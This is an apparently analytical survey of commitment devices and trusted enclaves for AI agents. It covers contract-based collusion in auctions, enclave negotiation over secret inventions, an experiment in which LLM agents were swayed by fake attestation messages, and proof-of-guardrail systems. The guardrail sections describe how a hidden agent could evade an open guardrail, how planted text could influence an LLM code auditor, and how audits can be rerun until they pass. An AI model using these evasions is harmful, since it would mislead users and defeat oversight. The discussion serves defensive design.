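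A can also lead the attack, with a harsher contract that bids 61 unless the others commit to bidding 1. Nobody would believe this threat without the contract, since A would be paying 61 for a laptop it values at 40. But if A carried it out, B would lose its laptop and C would have to pay 61, so both prefer the raffle.

| Expected gain | Ordinary auction | C commits first | A commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
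| A (value 40) | 0 | 19.5 | 38 |
| B (value 60) | 19 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| C (value 100) | 59 | 98 | 49.5 |
| Seller's revenue | 82 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 160 | 150 | 120 |

When A commits first, C loses too. The total falls because the laptops no longer always go to the agents that value them most. B can't lead an attack here because it can't threaten anything worse than its ordinary bid, and C prefers a certain gain of 59 to a raffle worth 49.5.

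The attack also works in a second-price auction, where the winners would pay the highest losing bid. Honest bidding is the best choice in that auction only if bidders can't make their bids depend on each other's contracts. Ethereum's rule for transaction fees is also vulnerable. Users pay a base fee, which the network destroys, and a tip to whoever produces the block, and the attack removes most of the tips.

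For the attack to succeed, the bidders' values must be fairly close together. Suppose n bidders compete for m items and the leader reserves k of them, including its own, for bidders who get one for certain. Ignoring the tiny bids, a bidder with value v prefers the raffle if

v/w < (n − k)/(n − m),

where w is the highest value that would lose the ordinary auction. In the example with C leading, B's ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, and the limit is 2. A leader can give reserved items to the bidders most reluctant to join, or use them to allow for bidders who haven't noticed the attack.

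Landis and Schwartzbach conclude that the attack will almost always work if values are uniformly distributed and bidders outnumber items by less than 53%. The incentive to join looks weaker than that suggests. Suppose 150 bidders with values spaced evenly from 0 to 100 compete for 100 items, and the highest bidder leads the attack and reserves only one item for itself. The second-highest bidder then gains about 66 on average whether or not it joins. Bidders who dislike risk would be harder to recruit, because they prefer a certain gain to a raffle with the same average gain.

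Sellers can also use contracts against buyers. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) models a buyer who visits sellers one after another, all offering the same item, which costs them nothing to supply. If the item is worth 100 to her and she loses a tenth of her gain by moving on to the next seller, competition holds the first seller's price to 10. With contracts, the first seller can threaten to undercut any seller who doesn't commit to charging more than he does, which lets him charge almost 100. The sellers represent block producers, who can profit from the trades they include. Landis and Schwartzbach believe nobody could deploy this attack today, partly because the instructions available to contracts on most blockchains are too limited.

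### Mechanisms that resist

Landis and Schwartzbach call a mechanism Stackelberg resilient if letting participants deploy contracts, in whatever order, does not change its equilibrium payoffs. They compare two escrow services.

In the first, which Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari designed in 2019, the seller of a digital file publishes the file's hash, and the buyer and seller each leave a deposit. If the buyer disputes delivery, the service hashes the delivered file and compares the result with the published hash. A buyer who disputes falsely loses her deposit.

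Suppose the file is worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 70 and the deposit is 20. The seller can deploy a contract that delivers the right file only if the buyer's contract binds her to falsely dispute it. If she complies, she gets the file but forfeits the deposit, so she gains 10 instead of 30. If she refuses, she gains nothing. The seller earns no more than he would from an honest sale, so the attack requires some malice. It also requires a buyer who can bind herself by contract, because otherwise she would accept the right file once it arrived.

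The second service, which Schwartzbach designed in 2021, is resilient. It sends disputes to an outside judge who sometimes makes mistakes, so a false dispute might cost the seller his money, and he has no reason to provoke one. The deposits also make his threat not to deliver too weak to force the buyer into a false dispute.

Both services are safe if only one side can deploy a contract, so testing a mechanism with only one participant able to commit can miss an attack. However, Landis and Schwartzbach prove that a mechanism that resists such attacks when a given number of participants can commit also resists them when fewer can.

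### Who decides which commitment comes first

On a blockchain, the order of commitments depends on whoever arranges transactions into the next block. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) use this to question the assumption, common in research on cooperation between AI systems, that agents can commit and that the commitment device is neutral.

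Their main example is a congestion game, in which participants choose routes through a network and crowding makes a route worse for everyone on it. Traders who swap digital assets play such a game, since each order can pass through several exchanges and change the prices there. Each trader delegates the choice of route to a transaction, which is a program, and sends it to be included in a block.

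The block producer sees these programs before they run. He can simulate them repeatedly and insert his own orders just before or after them. Suppose an agent's order sets a limit of 70 for a token that now costs 60. The block producer can buy first to push up the price, let the agent buy at 70, and then sell. As in an ascending auction with shill bids, he can work out from the published limit how much he can take. Researchers call such profits maximal extractable value (MEV).

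Sun and colleagues expect agents to compete to be the "Stackelberg player", who commits first and can take nearly the whole gain from cooperation. An agent might flood the network so that its rivals' commitments don't arrive in time, or bribe the mediator. In the game of chicken, a fair coin that decides who yields gives each player an average payoff of 2, while a player who secretly controls the coin gets 3. The loser can't prove the coin was rigged, because a fair coin could have landed the same way. In a similar traffic-light game, Sun and colleagues find that a bribe raises a player's payoff from an average of 4.3 to 7.

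They also mention an incident in which someone exploited unequal payoffs in a commitment scheme and caused a loss of $20 million. They say little about how it happened, but cite it as a warning about schemes that let participants break their commitments and then penalize them. Such schemes are cheap to run, but they fail when a rare opportunity is worth far more than the penalty, such as when a participant who would forfeit $100,000 can earn millions by breaking a commitment. An enclave that builds the blocks could keep transactions hidden until their order is fixed, provided the enclave is sound.

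### Agreements that harm neither side

Commitments can also reduce the conflict in the game of chicken. The players could agree to toss a coin to decide who yields, but if each expects the other to yield, each expects a payoff of 3 and rejects a coin toss worth 2. A player who privately expects less still has a reason to claim to expect more.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, look for agreements that players can make without settling what would otherwise happen. A safe Pareto improvement replaces the game with one that has the same strategic structure, but in which every outcome is at least as good for both players and some are better.

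For example, suppose the seller could also accept the buyer's price and add a year of technical support, which would give the buyer 5 and the seller 0 whether or not she insists. He would never do this on his own, because yielding without adding support gives him at least 1. But the total of 5 is more than the 4 they can otherwise share. They agree to play chicken with tokens. Each secretly writes "insist" or "yield", and contracts bind them to take the actions assigned to that pair of tokens.

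| Tokens | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One insists, the other yields | 3 and 1 | 3 and 2 |
| Both yield | 2 each | 2.5 each |
| Both insist | −10 each | −3.5 each |

In the first two cases, the seller provides the support and the buyer pays him his share of the 5. If both insist, a public random draw cancels the sale with probability 48%, and if the sale goes ahead, they split the 5 equally.

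Each new payoff is half the old one plus 1.5, so both players have the same incentives to insist or yield as before. Neither does worse, however they would have played. They can't simply remove the collapse, because insisting would then be safe and both would do it.

The argument assumes that players ignore actions that are worse no matter what the other player does, and that they play two games the same way if the payoffs differ only in scale and starting point. Without the technical support, the agreement would not work, because three of the four outcomes would already have the maximum combined payoff of 4, so neither player could gain there without the other losing.

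Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest using an outsider in such cases. If both tokens are "insist", the players could complete the sale for 2 each and then pay the outsider 12 each, which leaves each with −10, as before. The outsider buys the right to these payments in advance. If he expects both tokens to be "insist" once in a hundred games, he will pay up to 0.24, which the players can divide. He would also profit from bribing an agent to insist, so he must have no influence over the agents. The method works for almost any game in which the total payoff varies.

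Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, focus on promises that others can check afterwards from what the players did. A court or a smart contract can enforce such a promise without knowing how an agent reached its decision, so the agent needs no enclave. Earlier proposals had principals give their agents altered goals, which is much harder to verify. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) instead uses programs that read each other and "renegotiate" by switching to an outcome that is better for both if their default choices would lead to a wasteful one.

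### Paying to read the other player

A player who can't get the other player to commit may still be able to predict him by running a copy of his program. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to do this before acting. They prove that cheap simulation makes better outcomes possible for both players when the only obstacle to cooperation is that the simulating player can't trust the other.

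Suppose the buyer must pay in advance. If the seller then delivers, both gain 1. If he cheats, he gains 2 and she loses 2. Without simulation, he would cheat, so she doesn't pay and both get nothing. If simulating him reduces her payoff by 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which she simulates him half the time and he cheats 5% of the time. She then gains 0.85 on average and he gains 1. He still cheats occasionally because she would stop simulating him if he never did.

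This works because the simulation shows her what he will actually do. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and Sauerberg (2024) consider a simulator who learns only the probabilities of the other player's actions. The seller could then cheat almost one time in three and she would still pay him. She would gain almost nothing from trading, so the simulation would not be worth its cost, and without it he would cheat every time. They prove that this kind of simulation helps in only some games of trust, and in none where the simulated player can respond to the simulator's action. It can still help if, for example, the buyer can choose how much to pay in advance. An attestation of a randomized policy has the same limit, since it certifies the probabilities but not the outcome of the random draw.

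In other games, simulation can help either player at the other's expense, or hurt both. In chicken, the player who simulates the other may lose as a result. If the buyer knows that the seller will read her program before he acts, she can submit one that never yields, and he will yield.

### What a designer has to assume

A designer can no longer assume that participants choose their bids separately once the rules are public. Before bidding, they choose what to bind themselves to, and incentive compatibility in the auction alone doesn't determine how they will behave in this larger game. The designer should test a mechanism with every participant able to commit, trying each one as the first to commit.

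Banning contracts from the auction platform wouldn't stop bidders from committing, because, as Landis and Schwartzbach note, they could also do so through deposits or reputation. Bidding agents in enclaves could attest their programs to each other privately, and the seller would see only three low bids. Sealing the bids doesn't help if bidders can prove to each other what they will bid. The deposits that restrain a dishonest auctioneer don't help either, because these bidders open every bid they make.

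When contracts leave several equilibria, a designer may be unable to predict which one participants will reach. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) suggests that safe improvements could help compare mechanisms then, since one mechanism may give a better outcome than another however participants choose among the equilibria.

In the auction of two laptops, a published minimum price of 30 stops both attacks. When C leads, B expects only 15 from the raffle, so it prefers its ordinary gain of 19. When A leads, C expects 35 from the raffle but would still gain 39 if A carried out its threat, so C refuses. The seller again receives 82. A minimum of 20 would be too low to stop either attack, though the seller would then receive 41 instead of 3.

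## Two agents negotiating over an invention inside an enclave

A laptop seller can let buyers examine the machine before they bid, but an inventor selling a secret can't show it to buyers without giving it away. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that a buyer doesn't know what information is worth to her until she has it, and by then she has it for nothing. Economists call this the disclosure paradox.

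Arrow added that the paradox would vanish if the seller could keep property rights over the use of the information. But he thought the law could protect these rights only partly, because using information reveals some of it. A buyer who can't inspect an idea may offer the average value of past ideas of the same kind. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) explains that sellers with better ideas then withdraw, the average falls, and the market can collapse.

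*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the buyer and the seller each send an AI agent into an enclave. The buyer's agent can inspect the invention there, and either pays for it or leaves without it. An ordinary non-disclosure agreement (NDA) works only if the seller notices misuse of the invention and can prove it in court. The paper cites a study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, which found that many deals never form because the founder fears imitation.

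### A price for a secret

In the model, an invention has a value ω between 0 and 1, which only the seller knows. The buyer considers every value equally likely. Without the buyer's investment, the seller can realize only a fraction α₀ of the value. If the invention is worth 0.8 and α₀ is 0.4, he gets 0.32 on his own.

He can disclose all of the invention or a part of it worth ω̂. If the buyer pays a price P for that part, the payoffs are

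seller: P + α₀(ω − ω̂), buyer: ω̂ − P.

If she uses what she has seen without paying, the payoffs are the same except that P is zero, so she gains by not paying, whatever he has disclosed. Economists call this hold-up, because she exploits a disclosure he can't take back. He expects this, so he discloses nothing, and she won't invest in an invention she hasn't seen. He ends up with 0.32 and she with nothing, so they lose the other 0.48.

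With an enclave, the negotiation runs as follows:

1. The buyer and the seller each delegate to an agent in the enclave. If either refuses, there is no deal.
2. The buyer gives her agent a budget, and the seller gives his agent the invention.
3. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and the two bargain over a price.
4. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the buyer and the money to the seller. If either leaves or time runs out, it deletes everything.

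Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents reach the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. If the seller receives u, he gains u − 0.32 and the buyer gains 0.8 − u. The product is largest when the gains are equal, at 0.24 each, so the price is 0.56. In general, the seller's share of the value is θ = (1 + α₀)/2, which is 0.7 here. Both sides do better than without the enclave.

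The enclave doesn't guarantee an equal split. The buyer could try to get more by setting a tight budget, which binds her agent much as the published limit of 70 bound the laptop buyer's. With a budget of 0.4, her agent can't pay 0.56, and the seller would rather accept 0.4 than the 0.32 he gets without a sale. Stephenson and colleagues argue that he can respond by disclosing less. If he holds back a part worth 0.23, the remaining 0.57 has a price of 0.4, and he earns another 0.09 from the part he kept. The buyer then gains only 0.17, compared with 0.24 with an ample budget. Holding back a part doesn't work if the invention is useful only as a whole.

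### Forgetting that others can rely on

The arrangement depends on the buyer's agent being able to forget. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that an AI system can credibly commit to erasing private information, while people and organisations can't reliably forget at will. Schlegel and Sun model this ability as an imaginary pill that removes chosen memories and lets others see that the player took it. They suggest that an enclave could serve the same purpose for a language model, and cite measurements showing that confidential computing on Nvidia's Hopper chips reduces performance by less than 7%.

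A player can gain when others know it will forget what it learns. Schlegel and Sun give the example of a shop that sells the same product to the same customer on two successive days. The shop knows only that the product's value to him is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If it remembers what he did, it will charge 0.6 on the second day to a customer who bought on the first. He anticipates this and is less willing to buy on the first day, so the shop's best first-day price is 0.3, and it earns 0.45 on average over the two days. If the customer knows the shop will forget him overnight, he has no reason to avoid buying on the first day. The shop then charges 0.5 each day and earns an average of 0.5 over the two days.

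Even after deletion, the buyer learns whether the agents reached a deal. If she writes her agent to refuse any battery that contains cobalt, a refusal gives her a clue about the design without paying, and she could learn more by sending in a series of differently written agents. The seller should therefore check her agent's program as well as the enclave's, and limit how many sessions she may have.

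The buyer may also want the seller to forget the secret, so that he can't sell it again to her rival. In Schlegel and Sun's version, about a spy with a list of names, the buyer can require the spy to take the pill too. An enclave can't erase an inventor's memory of his own invention, so the buyer still needs a contract or a patent to protect against resale.

### The largest secret worth protecting

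The company that hosts an enclave might break into it if the secret inside were valuable enough. Stephenson and colleagues therefore spread the secret over n enclaves from different providers, using an encryption scheme in which any k of them can recover it and fewer than k reveal nothing about it. They work out how valuable the secret can be before k providers would gain by colluding.

Suppose each provider's breach has a probability p of coming to light, independently of the others. All k escape detection with probability (1 − p)^k, and each then takes an equal share of the secret, worth ω/k. Otherwise the plot comes to light and each provider loses C. Collusion doesn't pay if

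(1 − p)^k × ω/k ≤ (1 − (1 − p)^k) × C.

Multiplying both sides by k and dividing by (1 − p)^k gives the largest safe value:

ω ≤ k(1 − (1 − p)^k)C/(1 − p)^k.

Stephenson and colleagues state the same bound, but the inequality just before it uses p^k as the probability of detection. That is the probability that all k breaches are detected, which would make larger plots less likely to be caught.

For a rough estimate, they assume five providers, any three of which can recover the secret, and a detection probability of 0.5% for each. They also assume that a provider caught stealing would lose its whole business in confidential computing. They value that business at $7.5 billion per provider, based on forecast annual industry revenue of $15 billion, a 25% profit margin and a 10% discount rate. With these numbers, the bound is about 0.045C, or $340 million. Their own estimate is higher because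 they assume that a conspiracy attracts more attention as it grows, so they replace the exponent k with k². This raises the chance of detecting three colluders from 1.5% to 4.4%, and the bound to about $1 billion.

If the unit of value is a billion dollars, the invention worth 0.8 is safe on their assumption but not if detection is independent. With independent detection, the seller should disclose only a part worth 0.34, for which he would get 0.24, and he would get another 0.18 from the rest. His total of 0.42 is more than the 0.32 he gets without an enclave but less than the 0.56 he gets with a fully secure one.

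The estimate depends heavily on p, for which the paper offers no evidence. If p were 10%, the bound would be about 25 times as high. The estimate also depends on whether the enclaves fail separately. If all three use the same chip design, one technique may break them all, and the thieves may face only a single 0.5% chance of detection. The bound then falls to about 0.015C, or $113 million.

An outsider is harder to deter, because he has no confidential-computing business to lose. Suppose he finds a flaw that all three enclaves share, has a 0.5% chance of being caught, and would lose $10 million if caught. His expected loss is about $50,000, so he gains on average by stealing any secret worth more than that plus the cost of the attack. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on enclaves, including some that exploit cache timing and memory access patterns.

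The same providers would also guard many secrets at once. If three of them collude, they can steal every invention they hold and lose their businesses only once. The bound therefore applies to the total value of everything they guard.

### When the agents make mistakes

The model so far assumes that both agents do exactly what their principals want. Stephenson and colleagues also consider a buyer's agent that aims for the right price but makes random errors. These errors do limited damage because the buyer's budget caps what her agent can pay and the seller's agent rejects any offer below his share.

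The buyer sets the budget before she knows the invention's value, so she sets it at 0.7, the right price for the most valuable invention possible. For the invention worth 0.8, the right price is 0.56. An error of +0.3 would make her agent pay 0.86, but the budget limits the payment to 0.7 and she still gains 0.1. After an error of −0.05, her agent offers 0.51 and the seller's agent refuses. The budget protects her less with less valuable inventions. If the invention is worth 0.2, an error of +0.3 makes her agent pay 0.44, which is within the budget.

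Stephenson and colleagues conclude that these limits preserve most of the gains from trade even when agents err often. Their model supports a weaker conclusion. Without errors, a buyer facing sellers with a share of 0.7 gains 0.15 on average. Now suppose that every error between −E and E is equally likely. Half the errors are negative, and each of these ends the negotiation, however small it is. The buyer's average gain therefore drops to about 0.075 as soon as there are any errors at all. For E up to 0.7, working through their model gives

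0.075 − E/4 + E²/8.4,

which reaches zero when E is about 0.36. Without the cap, it would reach zero at 0.3, so the cap helps only a little.

For much larger errors, with E at twice the seller's share, the paper calculates the buyer's average gain as (6 − 11θ)/24. This is −0.07 when θ is 0.7, so she would do better to stay out of the enclave. The gain is positive only when θ is below 6/11, which means the seller could realize no more than about 9% of the invention's value on his own.

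Small errors are easier to deal with. If E is 0.01, the buyer can tell her agent to add 0.01 to every offer. Errors then never push the offer below the seller's share, and the buyer's average gain rises from about 0.07 to 0.14.

In the model, the seller's agent can also make mistakes, but only by disclosing too little. This lowers the price but doesn't leave the seller worse off than if he had stayed out of the negotiation.

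### What the buyer doesn't think to ask

The model also assumes that the buyer's agent knows what the invention is worth once it has seen what the seller's agent discloses. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, show how this assumption can fail even when the seller never lies. Suppose the buyer thinks a new battery has a 10% chance of working in cars. A laboratory test raises her estimate to 40%, but a second test, which casts doubt on the first, would lower it to 20%. The probabilities come from their example, which isn't about batteries.

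They value information by how much it improves a forecast's score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what actually happened. By the buyer's estimate, the first test improves her expected score by 0.31, while both tests together improve it by only 0.04. The seller therefore earns more by leaving out the second test, and the buyer can overpay even if the enclave runs perfectly. If her agent knew about the second test, it could ask for the result and treat a refusal as bad news, but it may not know that the test was done.

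An agent could buy advice before it buys the invention. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that the agent must remember this advice when it makes later decisions. In their example, an agent chooses between raw beans, boiled beans and rice. Raw beans are toxic, rice is unhealthy, and boiling removes the toxins. An agent that uses the tip about boiling only to decide which other facts to buy, and then forgets it, will learn that beans are toxic and choose rice over boiled beans. In their protocol, the agent keeps all the information it has bought until it makes the final choice. They prove that an agent that doesn't yet know what information it will be offered should prefer this protocol to any other in which a decision can use the information offered for it only if the agent has bought that information. In an enclave, an outside expert's agent could examine the invention, advise the buyer's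 agent and then forget what it saw.

*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) tested buying agents in a simulated market for passages from 725 research papers. The agents could read a passage before deciding whether to buy it, and the market's software erased any passage they didn't buy. Agents that could inspect passages gave better answers to their principals' questions. But the models, which included GPT-4 and are now old, also showed biases that led to irrational choices. One test offered two rewordings of the same passage, so buying both wasted money. The models often chose more rationally when the researchers had them stage a debate between a character who wanted the best information and one who objected to overspending.

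A buyer may not know what to ask, which is also why Stephenson and colleagues prefer an enclave to zero-knowledge proofs. A seller could prove that his invention lifts 10,000 pounds on little fuel, and a buyer expecting a forklift might receive an elephant. The proof would be correct, but she never asked whether the invention needed 40 gallons of water a day. An agent inside the enclave can see that the invention is an elephant, so it knows which questions to ask.

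A proof can also reveal too much. During the Second World War, the mere news of a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends. Stephenson and colleagues think that another cryptographic method, indistinguishability obfuscation, could in principle replace the enclave by hiding how the whole negotiating program works. Nobody can yet do this efficiently.

### Language models that are told they are in an enclave

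The seller in the model discloses everything because he knows the enclave is secure. A language model negotiating for him has access only to its context window, the text it receives as input. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) studied how models use such text after an earlier trial had gone wrong.

In that trial, language models played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then move at the same time. In one version, the players could negotiate under enclave-style rules, which kept their plans secret if they didn't reach a pact. Bottazzi and Park expected more and stronger alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly. Bottazzi and Park suspect that the models didn't recognize that they were safe. Another possible reason is that secrecy doesn't stop an ally from breaking a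 pact. Bottazzi and Park don't report figures for the trial.

For the main experiment, they wrote ten inventions and had ten models act as the seller's agent. Each model read a summary of the disclosure paradox and of the enclave solution, with instructions to balance progress towards a deal against the risk of leaks. A buyer's agent then asked for the full technical details. There were four conditions:

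- The prompt said that the agent was not in a TEE and that its messages might leak.
- The prompt said that the agent was in a TEE.
- The prompt said the same and told the agent to call a verification tool, which reported a valid attestation.
- The prompt was identical to the previous one, but the tool reported a failed attestation.

Bottazzi and Park ran every combination five times, for a total of 2,000 runs. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored how much of the invention each reply disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

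| Model | No TEE | TEE claimed | Attestation passes | Attestation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Grok 3 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.281 | 0.060 |
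| Grok 4 | 0.202 | 0.414 | 0.599 | 0.004 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.318 | 0.444 | 0.356 | 0.105 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.453 | 0.006 |
| Mean | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |

On average, a bare claim of security raised disclosure by 0.142, and a passing attestation added only 0.023. The attestation's effect varied widely between models: seven disclosed more after it passed, and three disclosed less. Excluding GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attestation raised mean disclosure from 0.39 to 0.54. Those two models disclosed nothing in more than half of their runs with a passing attestation. This condition added an order to use a tool as well as the evidence itself, so perhaps they often reported on the check instead of describing the invention. Testing a tool that returned an irrelevant result would have helped to separate the effect of the order from the effect of the evidence.

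A failed attestation had a more consistent effect. All ten models disclosed less than when the prompt said there was no TEE. This is reasonable, because a failed check suggests that somebody is lying about the enclave. GPT-5.2 still disclosed 0.437 on average, more than five of the other models did when the attestation passed.

Claude Opus 4.6 was both the judge and one of the ten sellers, so it scored its own replies. A judge that was too lenient or too strict overall would shift the scores in all four conditions together, so such a bias probably doesn't explain the differences between them. Bottazzi and Park treat higher disclosure as a sign that a model believes disclosing is safe, because full disclosure is the rational choice in a secure enclave. But it is hard to say what a good score would be, because the prompt also mentioned that real TEEs are imperfect, and a cautious model may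 have understood the evidence and still disclosed less.

The attestations were also simulated. There was no enclave, and the tool returned prepared text. Bottazzi and Park argue that this doesn't matter, because a model would see the same kind of text in a real enclave. They also point out that nobody outside a real enclave could read the replies to score them. But if a model can't tell a real attestation from a prepared one, a dishonest host could deceive it the same way. In this experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed nearly three times as much after reading false messages that the attestation had passed.

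The seller should therefore check the attestation himself before giving his agent the invention. He can do this with ordinary software on his own computer, then send the invention encrypted so that only the attested program can read it. His agent still has only a statement in its prompt that it is safe, and models given only such a claim disclosed less than half of the invention on average. A guarantee changes how agents negotiate only if they can assess it, so if they can't, the seller has to decide for them how much to disclose. He could tell his agent to disclose everything, which Bottazzi and Park didn't test, or have the enclave's program give the whole invention to the buyer's agent and leave his own agent to negotiate only the price.

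## An agent that attests to its own guardrail

A principal may want to publish only part of an agent's policy. A company that sells financial advice through an agent could publish its guardrail, the program that checks what the agent says and does and blocks anything that breaks a rule, but keep secret the instructions that make the agent worth paying for. Without proof, customers would have to take the company's word that the guardrail is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company can prove it.

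### From open code to a signed answer

The developer puts the guardrail inside a wrapper, an open-source program that handles everything passing between the agent and the outside world. An exchange then runs as follows:

1. The developer starts the wrapper in an enclave, which measures it.
2. The developer loads the private agent into the running wrapper. The measurement doesn't cover the agent, so it reveals nothing about it.
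3. A user sends a message. The agent works out a response, and the guardrail checks the response and the steps that led to it.
4. The wrapper hashes the message and the final response together and obtains a signed attestation that contains this hash and the measurement.
5. The user checks the signature, recomputes the hash, and compares the measurement with the one that the published source code produces.

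If everything matches, the user knows that the published guardrail handled this response to this message.

The same design would suit a bargaining agent. The laptop buyer could publish a guardrail that blocks her agent from accepting any price above 70, and keep the rest of the agent secret. The seller would then know that the agent can't accept 75, whatever its private instructions are. He would learn the same thing from a zero-knowledge proof that her hidden limit is at most 70.

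Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers messages for its owner, and ran it as a bot on the messaging service Telegram. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and ran in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. Users have to trust Amazon's hypervisor to measure the program correctly. Inside the enclave, the wrapper gives the agent only one route to a language model and applies the guardrail to everything that passes through it.

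The paper tests two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, a model from Meta, classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Loki, a fact-checking tool, picks out the claims in a response and searches the web for evidence.

| Average time | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Response to the same messages | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
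| Response to the same questions | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing an attestation took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The enclave needed a machine that costs 19.2 cents an hour, because the whole system has to fit in the enclave's memory. An ordinary server large enough for OpenClaw costs about 1 cent an hour. The monthly cost is therefore roughly $140 instead of $8, a difference that might matter to a hobbyist but would hardly matter to a company.

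Jin and colleagues also altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the attestation in 100 and the response in 100, and the user's check detected the change every time. Hashes and signatures should catch such changes, so these trials mainly show that the software has no obvious mistakes.

The Telegram bot leaves the user's message out of the hash. In the published example, a user asks whether to put all of his $20,000 savings into a new crypto token, and the agent tells him not to. The attestation shows that the guarded agent wrote this answer, but not which question it was answering. A dishonest developer could reuse an answer to one question as the answer to another. The general design prevents this by hashing the message too, which also lets the user include a nonce that the attestation covers.

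### Why an executed guardrail doesn't make an agent safe

Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising their proof as a proof of safety. Guardrails make mistakes even when nobody is trying to evade them. In their tests, Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. Loki caught 81% of the false answers. A rule about prices is much easier to enforce, because comparing an offer with 70 requires no judgement.

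These error rates come from ordinary test messages. A dishonest developer can study the open guardrail and build an agent that misleads users without triggering it, so the rates for a hostile agent may be much worse. The private agent could also interfere with the wrapper if it can run commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing only text instructions in the private part to limit what it can do. They also recommend that users insist on guardrails that researchers have tested widely, since few users can judge one by reading its code.

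An attestation is as easy for a dishonest developer to produce as for an honest one, so it is evidence of a developer's honesty only if the guardrail hinders what a dishonest developer wants to do.

### When the policy itself is secret

Sometimes the principal wants to hide the part of the program that outsiders care about. If the buyer's whole program is secret, the seller can use its hash to confirm that he is facing the same program as last week, but he can't tell from the hash what the program will do.

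The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy in which a language model in an enclave reads the secret code and reports on weaknesses such as known vulnerabilities and backdoors. The enclave signs the report together with the hash of the code. When the agent later attests that it is running code with the same hash, users know the report applies to it. *πCreds* (2026) describes a credential of this form and points out that such audits would help even Apple's users, who can check that a running program matches a published build but still have to trust Apple's internal audit of the parts it hasn't released.

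Allen and colleagues give two reasons for preferring this to a zero-knowledge proof about the code. The first is that such a proof concerns a fixed file and doesn't show that the agent is running it. But an audit report doesn't show that either. The agent's own attestation does, and it could be used with a zero-knowledge proof too. Their second reason, that a property like "contains no backdoor" is hard to translate into equations, is more convincing.

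An auditor reads source code, while an enclave measures the compiled program, so someone has to show that the program came from that source. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) uses two more enclaves for this. One compiles the source and certifies that source code with hash s produces a program with measurement m. The other runs the audit and certifies that source code with hash s received a particular verdict under published settings. The seller checks that both certificates contain the same s and the same build settings, and that the buyer's agent attests m. He never sees the source or the compiled program. The compiler and the audit tools must be open to inspection, because otherwise the seller would have to trust whoever supplied them. Since the certificates describe fixed code, the developer can reuse them for every copy of the agent.

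Imamura's prototype runs Bandit, a scanner for common security mistakes in Python programs, in an Intel enclave. The seller wants to know whether the program could ever accept more than 70, but he would learn nothing about prices from a clean Bandit result. The design allows for such a check, because the developer can give the auditor a formal proof as a private input, and the auditor certifies that the proof is valid without publishing it. The seller gets much the same assurance as from Canetti and colleagues' zero-knowledge proofs about hidden mechanisms, with far less computation, but he has to trust the hardware.

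Without a formal proof, he has only the opinion of the model that read the code. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) calls this a "soft guarantee". Allen and colleagues leave open how reliable it is when somebody has written the code to pass the audit. The files could even contain text meant to influence the model. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a design for auditing private material, fixes the hash of the files before the audit begins, so a developer would have to plant any such text without knowing how the audit will go. This makes cheating harder, but a developer who can guess the questions could still prepare for them.

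Imamura concedes that a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones. He advises users to specify the audit they require, which prevents the developer from shopping among auditors. But if the auditor is a language model whose verdict varies from run to run, the developer can repeat the required audit until the code passes.

Jin and colleagues note that the developer can change the private agent without a new audit, because the attested guardrail stays the same.

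### Attesting what a model scored

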